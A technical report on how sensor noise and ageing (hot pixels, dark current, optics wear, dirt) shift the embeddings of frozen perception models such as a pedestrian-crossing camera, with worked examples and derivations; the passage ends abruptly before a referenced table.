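# Embedding drift from sensor noise in deployed perception models

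## What embedding drift is

A perception model is a machine-learning model that takes a sensor's output, such as a camera frame or a laser scan, and computes something about the scene, such as whether a pedestrian is in view and where. To do this, it converts each input into an embedding, an internal list of numbers that it uses for its task. Embedding drift is a change over time in the distribution of the embeddings a deployed model produces. Ageing sensors are one suspected cause. A sensor's noise, the variation in its output that does not come from the scene, can grow stronger or take on a new pattern over years of service, and this can change the embeddings even when the model has not changed.

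### Encoder, embedding and head

One example of a deployed perception system is a fixed camera on a pole beside a pedestrian crossing that passes every frame to a model, which outputs a box around each pedestrian. *Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction* (2025) covers real systems of this kind, which use thermal cameras at crossings with traffic lights.

The encoder is the part of the model that turns a frame into an embedding. The head, the last part, turns the embedding into an output such as a box or a class score. The image encoders that Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) trained on unlabelled pictures in *DINOv3* give an idea of the sizes involved. *DINOv3 Beats Specialized Detectors* (2026) compares three of them, which cut an image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and produce 384, 768 or 1,024 numbers per patch. A small thermal frame of 288 by 384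 pixels makes 432 patches, so the middle encoder would give 432 lists of 768 numbers. A head that draws boxes needs the whole grid because it uses the position of each patch. For monitoring, one list per frame is easier to handle, and averaging the 432 lists is a simple way to get one.

The head can be far smaller than the encoder. In *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025), researchers trained only a head of about 2.1 million weights on top of the largest DINOv3 encoder, which has about seven billion weights and outputs 4,096 numbers per image.

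Each layer of a network computes a list of numbers, so anyone monitoring the network has to choose which list to track. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (Almansour and Tonguz, 2026) uses the list that the classification layer takes as input.

### The same pixels in year one and year five

A frozen model keeps the same weights and stored statistics after deployment. The stored statistics are averages that some networks save during training and later use to rescale their internal values. Researchers often use "frozen" more narrowly, for an encoder that stays fixed while they train a head on it, as in the driving system of *The Constant Eye* (2026). In a frozen model at the roadside, the head stays fixed too.

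Such a model is a fixed function. It maps a frame $x$ to an embedding $z = f(x)$, using the same encoder $f$ every day. If an engineer saves a frame in year one and feeds it to the model again in year five, the embedding will be the same except for small rounding differences. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the last digits. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), which concerns language models, explains that repeat runs on one device typically match, while different generations of graphics chip can give slightly different results. Replacing the roadside computer could therefore change every embedding slightly.

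The distribution of embeddings can drift. Over a day the camera produces thousands of frames, and the encoder $f$ maps each one to a point in a 768-dimensional space. Let $P_t(x)$ be the distribution of frames around time $t$, and $P_t(z)$ the distribution of their embeddings. Since $f$ is fixed, $P_t(z)$ can change only if $P_t(x)$ does. But some changes in $P_t(x)$ don't affect $P_t(z)$, because an encoder can map quite different frames to the same embedding.

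A monitor has only samples from the distributions. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) follows the usual approach of comparing the embeddings of a batch of inputs from normal conditions, called the reference window, with the embeddings of the latest $n$ inputs, called the monitoring window.

### When the model itself changes

All of this fails if $f$ changes. Encoder drift is a change in the embedding of one and the same input, because the model itself has changed. The ordinary cause is an update. Image-search companies know the problem well, since they store embeddings of millions of pictures and compare each new query with them. After an update, old and new embeddings no longer match, and the company has to run every stored picture through the new encoder, a slow and expensive job that *Prototype Perturbation for Relaxing Alignment Constraints in Backward-Compatible Learning* (2025) tries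 to avoid by training new encoders to stay compatible with the old. At the crossing, an update would make a reference window from the old encoder useless. (Models that update themselves from the inputs they receive raise the same difficulty continuously.)

Hardware faults can also change a model that nobody updates. Radiation, timing errors or retention failures can flip the bits that store its weights. *Zero Memory Overhead Approach for Protecting Vision Transformer Parameters* (2025) found that flips in the lowest-order bits of image encoders had little effect on accuracy. Some faults are temporary, but others, such as the stuck bits that *From Bit-Position Sensitivity to Unequal Error Protection for DNN Inference Memory* (2026) attributes to ageing memory, persist and leave the camera's model computing a slightly different function.

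Encoding the same inputs repeatedly separates encoder drift from other kinds of drift. *NSVQ* (2026) does this during training with a fixed set of images, and the measured drift drops once the researchers freeze the encoder. The operator of the crossing could keep fifty frames from installation day and re-encode them every month. If their embeddings move by more than rounding error, the model has changed; otherwise, any drift in the live embeddings comes from the live frames.

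The literature does not consistently distinguish embedding drift from encoder drift. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) uses "embedding drift" for the change in embeddings when a language model's developer updates it, which this report calls encoder drift. The paper reports that perturbations of size 0.02 to the embeddings lowered a toxicity classifier's score from 85% to 50%, where 50% is equivalent to guessing. These perturbations were synthetic and did not come from an actual model update. The paper equates that size with a rotation of about one degree, but by its own formula, random noise of 0.02 in each of 896 coordinates rotates a unit-length embedding by about 30 degrees. If the noise was of that kind, the drop in score is much less surprising.

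### Steady noise and changing noise

Suppose the crossing is empty and the light does not change for a minute. Random noise still makes the pixel values vary from frame to frame, so the embeddings scatter around a point instead of being identical.

Random flicker in a sensor's readings does not cause embedding drift if its strength and pattern stay the same. It scatters the embeddings in year five the same way it did in year one, so their distribution does not change. The same is true of constant noise that is not random. A column of pixels that has read slightly too bright since installation shifts each frame's embedding, but it also did so in the reference window.

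Constant noise may still do harm. An encoder trained on images from cleaner cameras can perform badly from the first day, but this gap between training and deployment does not change over time. Much of the experimental evidence on "shift" concerns this kind of fixed gap. When Almansour and Tonguz trained a small network on one collection of aerial photographs and tested it on another, its accuracy fell from 98.2% to 84.4%. The collections differ in both geography and how the images were acquired, and the authors acknowledge that their design cannot isolate any single cause.

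Drift begins when the noise changes, for example when the flicker grows stronger or new bright pixels appear. Sensor drift is a broader term for any change over time in how a sensor responds to the same scene, including a change in its noise. *Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge* (Grover, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of large models on robots and other devices, argues that noise that varies with temperature and calibration that slips under vibration and wear persistently shift a frozen model's inputs, and can move its embeddings out of line with what it learned in training. The proposed mechanism is reasonable, but the survey does not follow one sensor's embeddings over time. Experiments mostly imitate drift. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) added artificial noise to small photographs, raised its severity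 in steps from zero to two, and tracked the model's estimated error rather than its embeddings.

Whether a daily cycle counts as drift depends on what the reference and monitoring windows cover. A camera that is noisier on warm afternoons shows no drift if both windows cover whole days of similar weather. If the reference window covered only cold mornings, every afternoon would look like drift.

### A cloud of four points

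In a simple example, the reference window holds four frames, each embedded as a point in two dimensions. The centre of this cloud of embeddings is the average of the four points.

| The cloud | Embeddings | Centre | Distance of each point from the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference window | (3, 2), (5, 2), (4, 1), (4, 3) | (4, 2) | 1 |
| Shifts | (4, 2), (6, 2), (5, 1), (5, 3) | (5, 2) | 1 |
| Widens | (2, 2), (6, 2), (4, 0), (4, 4) | (4, 2) | 2 |
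| Shrinks | (3.5, 2), (4.5, 2), (4, 1.5), (4, 2.5) | (4, 2) | 0.5 |
| Splits in two | (3, 2), (3, 2), (5, 2), (5, 2) | (4, 2) | 1 |

A new fixed pattern on the sensor could shift the cloud by adding roughly the same amount to every embedding. Stronger flicker could widen it. Noise or blur can shrink it by hiding the detail that set the frames apart, so that a crowded crossing and an empty one get similar embeddings. In the last row, the distribution differs from that of the reference window even though the centre and the distances are exactly the same, so a monitor that tracks only averages and spreads can miss drift.

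The difference between steady and changing noise also comes out in numbers. Suppose a noiseless camera would give the reference cloud, with a mean squared distance of 1 from the centre, and suppose noise adds an independent scatter with a mean squared distance of 0.44. Independent scatters add up in squared distance, so the total is 1.44 and the typical distance is its square root, 1.2. If the noise contributes 0.44 again in year five, the typical distance is still 1.2 and nothing has drifted. If the noise now contributes 1.25, the total is 2.25 and the typical distance has grown to 1.5. (A real encoder bends and stretches its inputs, so noise in the pixels rarely adds up so neatly in the embedding.)

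Suppose the model has a head that outputs "pedestrian" whenever the first number exceeds 4.6. In the reference window, only the frame at (5, 2) exceeds this threshold. After the shift, three frames exceed it. After the shrinkage, none do, so the model misses the pedestrian. The widened cloud still produces one detection, even though its points lie twice as far from the center.

### When the street changes

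Frames also change because the street changes. People switch from winter coats to T-shirts, a new bus route brings crowds, and electric scooters turn up that were rare when the engineers trained the model. These changes would make the embeddings drift even if the sensor were noiseless.

The effect on a task can be large. *Seasons in Drift* (Nikolov, Philipsen and colleagues, 2021) used footage from one fixed thermal camera on the harbour front in Aalborg, Denmark, collected in eight months. The researchers trained two standard people detectors on February frames and scored them from 0 to 1 on how well their boxes matched hand-drawn ones. One scored 0.79 on January frames and 0.49 on April frames; the other fell from 0.64 to 0.26. Each test used only 100 labelled frames, so the exact scores are uncertain, but the drops are too large to be explained by the small sample. This is about as close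 as published data come to the camera at the crossing. It provides little evidence about sensor noise, though, because temperature and humidity, which tracked performance most closely, affect both the scene and how a thermal camera reads it, and the footage cannot separate the two effects. The researchers also did not test whether the detectors' embeddings had drifted.

Embeddings also respond to changes in the scene. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) used an off-the-shelf encoder, DINOv2, to distinguish driving images taken in adverse conditions from normal ones. Given one image of each kind, the method ranked the adverse one as more unusual about 83% of the time. Fog and sensor noise can therefore both move the cloud of embeddings, and a shift alone does not show which one caused it.

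### Why operators watch embeddings at all

The most direct way to check whether the model still finds pedestrians is to count its mistakes. That takes labels, which for the crossing means a person drawing boxes on frames. Nikolov and colleagues used only 100 frames per test, partly to keep this work manageable. The second version of their dataset, *LTDv2* (2025), has almost 7 million annotations on just over a million frames, from a single camera over nine months. No city will label that much footage for each of its crossings. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US standards agency NIST, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) found the same complaint across the field, that labels often come late, cost too much or do not exist after deployment.

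Labels that arrive late can be nearly as unhelpful as no labels. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulated a mental health classifier whose precision, the share of its positive calls that are right, fell from 0.78 to below 0.70 over about 33 days. An alarm based on labels went off soon after the decline began if the labels were instant, several steps late if they took a week, and never within the simulated period if they took a month.

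Embeddings, by contrast, are available for every frame with almost no extra computation, because the model already computes them. However, they are only indirect evidence of performance. In the same simulation, the label-free monitors gave no reliable signal either. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a review of the field, describes the opposite error, in which a label-free method detects a shift that doesn't affect performance.

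Measuring embedding drift cannot detect a change that affects only the correct labels. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) altered only the true outcomes in credit-risk data. None of the label-free measures changed, because each is computed from the inputs and the model's outputs. Similarly, if the city decides that a person pushing a bicycle counts as a cyclist, the model at the crossing will start making mistakes on frames whose embeddings have not changed.

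## How a sensor's noise changes during its working life

Five terms make up the number that a camera records at one pixel, and age changes only some of them. Jöchl and Uhl (2025), in *Temporal Image Forensics*, a review of methods for dating photographs by the signs of ageing that a camera leaves in them, write the reading as

$$Y = I + IK + \tau D + c + \Theta$$

### One pixel, term by term

$I$ is the light from the scene, the only term that carries information about the street. $K$ is the pixel's sensitivity error, so a pixel with $K = 0.02$ reads 2% too high in any light. This error varies between pixels because of impurities in the silicon and small manufacturing faults. Across the sensor, the errors form a fixed pattern, which should not change over the years.

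$D$ is the dark current, charge that leaks into a pixel even when no light reaches it. The factor $\tau$ scales $D$ according to the exposure time, the temperature and the gain (the amplification that photographers set as ISO). The offset $c$ is a constant error. $\Theta$ is all remaining noise, mainly from the random arrival of light and random errors in the electronics that read out the pixel.

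In this model a healthy pixel has $D = 0$ and $c = 0$, although every real pixel leaks a little. Ageing raises $D$ and $c$ in individual pixels, while conditions change $\tau$ and the strength of $\Theta$. If we ignore $\Theta$, a damaged pixel with $K = 0$, $D = 5$ and $c = 20$ reads 175 instead of 150 at midday ($I = 150$, $\tau = 1$), an increase of a sixth. On a warm night ($I = 20$, $\tau = 8$), the same pixel reads 80 instead of 20, four times the healthy reading.

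Temperature affects both random noise and the fixed pattern, which is the part of the noise that repeats from frame to frame. In *Modelling dark current and hot pixels in imaging sensors*, Forcina and Carbone (2018) took dark frames, which are images with no light on the sensor, with one astronomy camera at three temperatures. In three-second exposures, the variance of the readings, excluding the brightest 0.2% of pixels, was about 303 at 0°C and about 470 at 10°C. The fixed pattern's variance rose from about 4 to 83, roughly twentyfold, while that of the random noise rose by about 30%. The pattern mostly kept its shape, so a pixel that read slightly high at 0°C read much higher at 10°C. A video camera exposes each frame for only a few hundredths of a second, so far less charge leaks in and the effect at the crossing would be smaller.

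### Hot pixels

A hot pixel is a pixel with an abnormally high dark current. It appears as a bright dot in the same place in every frame and stands out most in dark scenes. In two of the studies that Jöchl and Uhl review, 78% and 56% of hot pixels also had an offset.

A pixel usually turns hot because a fast particle hits the silicon and knocks an atom out of the crystal. Theuwissen (2005), in *Influence of Terrestrial Cosmic Rays on the Reliability of CCD Image Sensors*, puts the energy this takes at about 150,000 electronvolts. Most of the resulting gaps in the crystal close again, but about 2% survive, typically next to an impurity, and let charge leak into the pixel. The change happens from one frame to the next, and the pixel stays hot. Heat can repair the damage (in one test, a day at 110°C removed nearly all the defects), but this is impractical for a camera mounted on a pole.

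Hot pixels accumulate roughly linearly because the hits are independent and arrive at a constant average rate. If a sensor gains an average of $\lambda$ hot pixels a year, it will have about $\lambda t$ after $t$ years. The waiting times between defects should then follow an exponential distribution, and one study in the review confirmed this. The defects also do not cluster, whereas they probably would if the material were decaying from weak spots. Jöchl and Uhl found no clusters in their cameras either, though the defects were not spread perfectly evenly.

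### The evidence for neutrons

Theuwissen argues that cosmic rays cause hot pixels, based on comparing sensors kept in storage, flown by plane and carried by ship. He kept unused sensors on a shelf in Belgium for up to four years, measured them every few weeks or months, and found new hot pixels. Three millimetres of lead shielding did not help. He then flew sensors to Tokyo and back. About a day of flying produced as many hot pixels as 100 days on the shelf, and a second trip months later gave much the same result. An 80-day return voyage by ship, at sea level, produced no increase.

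Cosmic rays produce several kinds of particles in the atmosphere, and the mix changes with altitude, so comparing sensors at different altitudes can help identify which kind creates hot pixels. Sensors that spent three months in a laboratory at 3,450 metres on the Jungfraujoch in Switzerland developed large hot pixels about 10 times as fast as those in Belgium, and the measured factor at flight altitude was 100. Theuwissen calculated that neutrons are about 9 times as common on the Jungfraujoch and 118 times as common at flight altitude. These factors are closer to the measured ones than those for protons (20 and 616) or muons (2 and 4).

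In the last experiment, in a laboratory 250 metres underground and shielded from cosmic rays, bright hot pixels appeared 10 to 1,000 times less often than on the shelf, but faint ones appeared almost as often. Theuwissen suspects that damage where the silicon meets its oxide layer also causes hot pixels, and this damage would slightly raise the dark current of the whole sensor. Neutrons are therefore a well-supported cause of bright hot pixels but at best a partial cause of faint ones. Theuwissen tested only CCDs, an older type than the CMOS sensors in most cameras today, but he argues that neutrons damage silicon in the same way in both.

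### How many hot pixels in ten years

Chapman, Thomas and colleagues (2013), in *Empirical formula for rates of hot pixel defects*, fitted a power law to defects in real cameras. With a subscript added to keep the defect rate apart from the dark current $D$, it reads

$$D_{\text{hot}} = A\,S^{B}\,\mathrm{ISO}^{C}$$

where $D_{\text{hot}}$ is the number of new hot pixels per square millimetre per year and $S$ is the width of a pixel in microns. Jöchl and Uhl give these constants:

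| Sensor type | $A$ | $B$ | $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMOS | $10^{-0.98}$ | −3.03 | 0.506 |
| CCD | $10^{-1.849}$ | −2.25 | 0.687 |

Suppose the camera at the crossing has a CMOS sensor with eight million pixels, each 2 microns wide, and runs at ISO 400. The formula gives

$$0.105 \times 2^{-3.03} \times 400^{0.506} \approx 0.27$$

defects per square millimetre a year. The sensor covers 32 square millimetres, so it gains 8 or 9 hot pixels a year, or one about every six weeks, and about 85 in ten years. Chance alone would vary the ten-year total by about nine either way. Even then, only about one pixel in 94,000 is hot.

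Halving the pixel width raises the defect rate per square millimetre about eightfold. The formula also includes ISO because higher gain, though it does not damage pixels, amplifies faint defects until they become detectable. If the camera raised its gain to ISO 6400 at night, the formula would predict about 350 defects after ten years instead of 85. The real effect can be stronger. For example, in one study that Jöchl and Uhl cite, the count rose about sevenfold, from 34 at ISO 100 to 250 at ISO 1600, while the formula predicts a fourfold increase.

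The figure of 85 is only a rough estimate. *What Creates Noticeable Defects on Digital Imagers?* (Meneses, 2021), a thesis from the same research programme, draws on more than 30 cameras and about 15 years of data. Its two slightly different fits for CMOS sensors put the ten-year total nearer 60. The CMOS cameras it lists have pixels either wider than 4 microns or narrower than 1.6, so the value for 2 microns is an interpolation. The researchers also looked for defects in long exposures. *Exploring Hot Pixel Characteristics for 7 to 1.3 micron Pixels* (Chapman, Thomas and colleagues, 2018) used dark frames of up to two seconds, in which a faint hot pixel collects far more charge than in one frame of video.

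Jöchl and Uhl tested the formula on eight cameras, measured three times over about 17 months, and the rates matched only partly. For one Nikon, the formula predicted a rate of 3, but they measured 14 in the first interval and 9 in the second. A Konica Minolta gained the most defects at its lowest ISO setting, the opposite of the prediction. Two Pentax cameras gained none at ISO 3200, probably because they suppress defects automatically at high gain. The counts also depended on the exposure time and on how bright a pixel had to be to count as a defect. The formula is accurate enough to distinguish a hundred defects from ten thousand, but an operator who needs the number for a particular camera should count the defects in images taken with the lens covered.

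### Lenses under heat and cold

The optics also age because their parts expand and contract as the temperature changes. Manufacturers test for this by repeatedly heating and cooling cameras, which reproduces years of wear in much less time. *VALISENS* (Wan, Keen and colleagues, 2025), a German project that combines sensors on vehicles with sensors at intersections, ran such thermal-cycling tests under LV124, a German car industry standard. The tests showed no significant gradual loss of sharpness or calibration in the cameras' optics, and the project turned to detecting sudden faults instead. The paper does not give the number of cameras or cycles, so it is hard to judge how small a change the tests would have revealed.

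Pandey (2026), in *Evaluating optical performance degradation of automotive cameras under accelerated aging*, reports a more detailed test that did find a change. It put six production cameras through 2,000 cycles, equivalent to 80% of their lifetime under the standard. Sharpness rose over the first 250 cycles, levelled off and then declined slowly, apparently because the image sensor had moved slightly forward. All six cameras still resolved fine detail well at the end. Yet a statistical model could estimate a camera's age from its sharpness measurements with an average error of only 126 cycles, so ageing too mild to matter to a manufacturer can still change the image in a consistent way.

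Defocus from ageing may have little effect on object detection at short range. Pandey, Kühn and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating the effect of age-induced defocus on object detection performance*, modified a camera to move its sensor out of focus by up to 50 microns. Standard detectors performed well on people, bicycles and cars up to 40 metres away, which would cover most pedestrian crossings, but performed poorly beyond 60 metres.

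Vibration seems to do less harm than heat. Kühn, Pandey and colleagues (2020) found strong evidence that ageing by vibration does not affect a lens's optical performance. This weakens part of Grover and colleagues' argument that vibration slowly shifts a model's inputs, although vibration could still loosen the mount and change where the camera points.

None of these experiments measured noise. The master's thesis *Development of a method to predict image sensor remaining useful lifetime* (2024) comes closer. It put an automotive image sensor through rapid temperature changes and tracked dead pixels, image quality and an object detector's confidence. The effect was minimal, smaller than that of rain or fog. But such tests cannot rule out a growing number of hot pixels, because they simulate years of temperature changes but not years of exposure to the neutrons that can create hot pixels.

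### Faster changes

Changing conditions can alter a frame more in one evening than ageing does in a year. As the sun sets, the camera lengthens its exposure and raises its gain, which amplifies the noise along with the picture. As the housing cools, the dark current falls. Temperature also affects the lens. In *Evaluation of thermally induced change in sharpness of automotive cameras*, Pandey, Unruh and colleagues tested ten lenses and measured a change of about 10% in a standard measure of sharpness between room temperature and 85°C. Heat can also shift the geometric calibration, which relates positions in the image to directions in the world. Kettelgerdes and Böhm measured a camera that senses distance with light at several operating temperatures and found that its calibration could partly predict its loss of sharpness.

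Dirt can build up on a sensor over months, or a single passing lorry can deposit it at once. It counts as sensor drift, though it is not noise in the strict sense. Wan and colleagues ran a detector on about 50 to 60 images for each of three lens conditions. On a scale from 0 to 1, it scored 0.65 with a clear lens, 0.54 with a broken one and 0.28 with a leaf covering part of the view.

Maintenance causes the most abrupt changes. A replacement sensor has its own sensitivity pattern and none of the old sensor's hot pixels, so two units of the same model can differ in every pixel even if their average noise is identical. New firmware may change how the camera removes noise, sharpens edges or compresses the picture, which alters every frame even though the sensor is the same. The table's entries for replacements and firmware are based on how cameras work, not on an experiment.

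| Cause | Time scale | Reversible? | Effect on the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutron damage | Sudden for each pixel, adds up over years | Only by prolonged heating | Fixed bright dots, strongest at night |
| Slow rise in dark current | Years | Not in normal use | Faint fixed pattern |
| Repeated heating and cooling of the optics | Years | No | Slight loss of sharpness |
| Temperature | Hours to seasons | Yes | More random noise and a stronger fixed pattern when warm; small changes in sharpness |
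| Higher gain at night | Seconds to hours | Yes | Stronger grain, more visible hot pixels |
| Dirt, ice or fogging | Minutes to months | Yes, by cleaning or drying | Blur, dark patches, hidden objects |
| Loose or knocked mount | Sudden or gradual | Yes, by realigning | Shifted or tilted view |
| Replaced sensor | Sudden | No | New fixed pattern, old hot pixels gone |
| New firmware | Sudden | Yes, if the old version is available | Different grain, sharpness and defect removal |

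Comparing dark frames taken years apart at the same temperature, gain and exposure would separate most of the sensor's ageing from the reversible changes, but a camera monitoring a crossing can rarely take them.

### What the camera hides from the model

The model at the crossing receives frames that the camera has already processed, and one processing step makes hot pixels worse. On most colour sensors each pixel sits behind a red, green or blue filter, and the camera estimates the two missing colours from the neighbouring pixels, so a hot pixel also distorts the colours estimated for its neighbours. Compression can spread the error further. Jöchl and Uhl cite a finding that two hot pixels within a block of 5 by 5 pixels can disturb a block of 16 by 16. A sensor with 20 million pixels and 128 defects has only a 4% chance of containing such a pair.

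To correct defects, a manufacturer typically records a sensor's bad pixels at the factory, and the camera fills in each one from its neighbours. Sarkar, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *FixPix*, point out that such a list misses every defect that develops later. Some cameras therefore search for bad pixels during use as well. One common method flags any pixel that has the highest or lowest value in its 3-by-3 block and replaces it with the median of the pixels around it. This method misses defects that lie close together, and it blurs edges. It could also erase a real point of light, such as a distant bicycle lamp.

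*FixPix* uses a neural network to find the defects. The researchers added artificial defects to 0.01% of the pixels in ordinary photographs, about ten times the share in the example above. The network found 99.6% of them in a large collection of images and 85% in a small one. Defects closer to the true pixel value were harder to find, so even good correction will tend to remove the bright dots and leave the faint ones.

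Correction software can hide almost all of the defects a camera's sensor develops with age. Jöchl and Uhl describe a test in which fingerprint scanners travelled on an aircraft for 127 days. Even if the aircraft was in the air for only a tenth of that time, the trip would be equivalent, by Theuwissen's ratio, to more than three years on the ground, yet the researchers found no new defects in the fingerprint images. The scanners had either developed none or suppressed them. The difference matters little for embeddings, because the model never receives the raw readings. But a software update that weakened the correction could expose years of accumulated hot pixels at once.

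### Lidar, thermal cameras and spacecraft

A lidar measures distance with laser pulses, so its noise appears as scatter in the positions of points. In *A Sensor-Aware Phenomenological Framework for Lidar Degradation Simulation and SLAM Robustness Evaluation*, Felix, Yu and colleagues (2025) put the typical error at 1 to 5 centimetres and used that range to add artificial noise to real scans. The range doesn't measure how much noisier a lidar becomes over time. To study this change, Kettelgerdes (2023) presents a test bench that heats and cools a lidar while recording its laser power, beam shape, dead pixels and calibration. Public data on such internal wear are scarce, as Wan and colleagues also note.

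The hot-pixel formula does not apply to the thermal cameras at many crossings, because they sense heat through tiny elements that warm up instead of collecting light in silicon. Their fixed-pattern noise changes with the camera's own temperature. Many of them close a shutter every few minutes to measure the pattern again and subtract it, so the image shifts in small jumps instead of drifting steadily.

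Radiation ages sensors much faster in space than on the ground. *Radiation effects on scientific CMOS sensors for X-ray astronomy* (2023) exposed two sensors for space telescopes to a proton beam. Their dark current rose by a factor of 110 to 447, depending on the temperature. Some pixels gained an offset and others became noisier from one reading to the next, so heavy radiation can change the random term $\Theta$ as well as $D$ and $c$. The researchers still judged the sensors fit for X-ray missions. *Addressing Camera Sensors Faults in Vision-Based Navigation* (Gallon, Schiemenz and colleagues, 2025), which uses images with simulated faults, describes how dust also affects spacecraft that land. Thrusters blow it off the ground and static electricity makes it stick to the lens, where nobody can wipe it off.

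## How input noise moves the embeddings of a fixed model

Random noise makes a pixel too bright about as often as too dark, so the pixel errors cancel out over many frames, but the resulting errors in the embedding usually don't. Encoders are nonlinear, so brightening and darkening a pixel by the same amount change the embedding by different amounts.

### Why the average embedding shifts

Suppose one of the numbers in an embedding is $f(x) = x^2$, where $x$ is the brightness of a pixel from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The pixel should read 0.5, but noise adds or subtracts 0.1 with equal probability. The output is 0.36 or 0.16 instead of 0.25, and its average is 0.26. With noise of 0.2, the outputs are 0.49 and 0.09, and the average is 0.29. Doubling the noise doubles the scatter around the average, from 0.1 to 0.2, but quadruples the average's shift from 0.25, from 0.01 to 0.04.

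Any smooth encoder behaves this way if the noise is small. Let $n$ be the noise in a frame $x$, independent from pixel to pixel, with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. A second-order Taylor expansion of one number $f_k$ of the embedding gives

$$f_k(x+n) \approx f_k(x) + \sum_i \frac{\partial f_k}{\partial x_i}\, n_i + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial^2 f_k}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\, n_i n_j$$

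The middle term averages to zero because each $n_i$ does. In the last term, the average of $n_i n_j$ is zero for two different pixels and $\sigma^2$ for a pixel paired with itself. The mean shift and the spread are therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[f(x+n)] - f(x) \approx \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\Delta f(x), \qquad \mathrm{Cov}[f(x+n)] \approx \sigma^2 J J^\top$$

The Laplacian $\Delta f$ is the sum of the second derivatives over all pixels and measures how strongly the encoder curves at this frame. The Jacobian $J$ is the matrix of first derivatives, which shows how steeply each number in the embedding changes with each pixel.

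Many networks also contain functions with a sharp corner, where the second derivative does not exist and the formula for the shift fails. The best known is the ReLU, which outputs zero for a negative input and leaves a positive input unchanged. Suppose the scene alone would put a ReLU exactly at its threshold. Half the time the noise is negative and the output is zero. The other half, the output equals the noise. For normally distributed noise, the average output is $\sigma/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about $0.4\sigma$. This is 0.04 for $\sigma = 0.1$ and 0.08 for $\sigma = 0.2$, so here the shift grows in proportion to the noise. (A camera that cuts off readings below black does the same to dark pixels, so noise can brighten a night scene before the frame reaches the model.)

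Current encoders often use the GELU, a ReLU with a rounded corner. The table compares the average rise in output for these functions.

| Function | $\sigma = 0.1$ | $\sigma = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth function with a Laplacian of 1 | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| ReLU at its threshold | 0.040 | 0.080 |
| ReLU with an input 0.2 above or below the threshold | 0.001 | 0.017 |
| GELU with an input of zero | 0.004 | 0.016 |

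When the input is 0.2 from the threshold, weak noise rarely pushes it across and has almost no effect. Doubling that noise increases the shift about twentyfold. An encoder can therefore seem insensitive to noise in its first years and respond more strongly later, even if the noise grows steadily.

In the rows for ReLU and GELU, $\sigma$ is the noise that reaches the unit, which can differ from the noise in the pixels. A unit that averages a patch of 16 by 16 pixels receives a sixteenth of the pixel noise, while one that subtracts a pixel from its neighbour receives 1.4 times the pixel noise. Units that respond to fine detail are therefore the most exposed to pixel noise.

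If the noise at the ReLU's threshold grows from 0.1 to 0.2 over the years, the average output drifts by 0.04. Averaging over many frames reduces the scatter but not this drift. For 100 frames of an unchanging scene at the higher noise level, the average is uncertain by about 0.012, so the drift would be detectable.

Hot pixels shift the average embedding even if the encoder is linear, because their error always has the same sign. If new defects add a fixed pattern $h$ to every frame, the embedding moves by about $J(x)h$, where $J(x)$ is the encoder's Jacobian. The effect is probably small, though. If the software shrinks the frame by averaging blocks of 4 by 4 pixels, the averaging reduces random noise to a quarter of its strength and the excess of a lone hot pixel to a sixteenth.

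### Displacements in CLIP

The derivation does not give the size of the shift in a real encoder, because $\Delta f$ and $J$ depend on the trained weights. Most of the measurements concern CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million image-text pairs to give an image and its description similar embeddings. CLIP classifies an image by comparing the image's embedding with those of phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and picking the closest.

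Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Beyond False Stability*, added noise to images from eight datasets and measured how far each image's embedding moved. They call this distance "latent drift", although it describes a single image and not a change over time. The distance grew with the strength of the noise, whether uniform or Gaussian.

Another plot shows the direction in which each embedding moved. Weak noise left the displacements of ordinary images near the centre of the plot, while strong uniform noise (48 on the 255-step brightness scale) moved them to the same side. This suggests that noise shifts the average embedding as well as scattering the embeddings, because scatter alone would produce displacements in all directions. However, the plot is a two-dimensional projection and does not give the size of the common shift. Accuracy on these images fell only gradually.

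### Variance collapse

Noise can also crowd the embeddings together, which Bao, Deng and He (2025), in *Mint*, call variance collapse. They measured the variance between classes and the variance within classes. The first is the average squared distance from each class centre to the centre of all the embeddings. The second is the average squared distance from each image's embedding to the centre of its own class. Classification is easier when the first is large and the second is small.

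They tested CLIP on CIFAR-100-C, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes with 15 types of artificial corruption, including noise, blur, fog and compression, at five severities. For every type of corruption, both variances fell as severity rose. At the highest severity, Gaussian noise reduced accuracy the most, from 68.4% on clean images to 19.7%.

The researchers explain the collapse with a theorem about a simplified encoder. It assumes two equally common classes and represents each image by a vector with four parts:

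- a class part, which is $\mu$ for one class and $-\mu$ for the other
- an irrelevant part, such as the background, with $d_{\text{irr}}$ entries that are randomly $1$ or $-1$
- a shift $s\delta$, which is the same for every image and grows with the severity $s$
- a noise part, with $d_{\text{noise}}$ entries that are randomly $s$ or $-s$

The encoder only scales this vector to length 1, as CLIP does in its last step. Before scaling, every image has the same squared length,

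$$Z^2 = \|\mu\|^2 + d_{\text{irr}} + s^2\left(\|\delta\|^2 + d_{\text{noise}}\right)$$

The two class centres differ only in the sign of $\mu$. With the number of images tending to infinity, Theorem 3.1 gives

$$V_{\text{between}} \to \frac{\|\mu\|^2}{Z^2}, \qquad V_{\text{within}} \to \frac{d_{\text{irr}} + s^2 d_{\text{noise}}}{Z^2}$$

Corruption adds to $Z^2$ but not to $\|\mu\|^2$, so the variance between classes must fall. The variance within classes also falls if the shift is large enough that $\|\delta\|^2 > \|\mu\|^2\, d_{\text{noise}}/d_{\text{irr}}$. The table uses $\|\mu\|^2 = 10$, $d_{\text{irr}} = 20$, $\|\delta\|^2 = 30$ and $d_{\text{noise}} = 10$. Its last column is the squared length of the average embedding, $s^2\|\delta\|^2/Z^2$.

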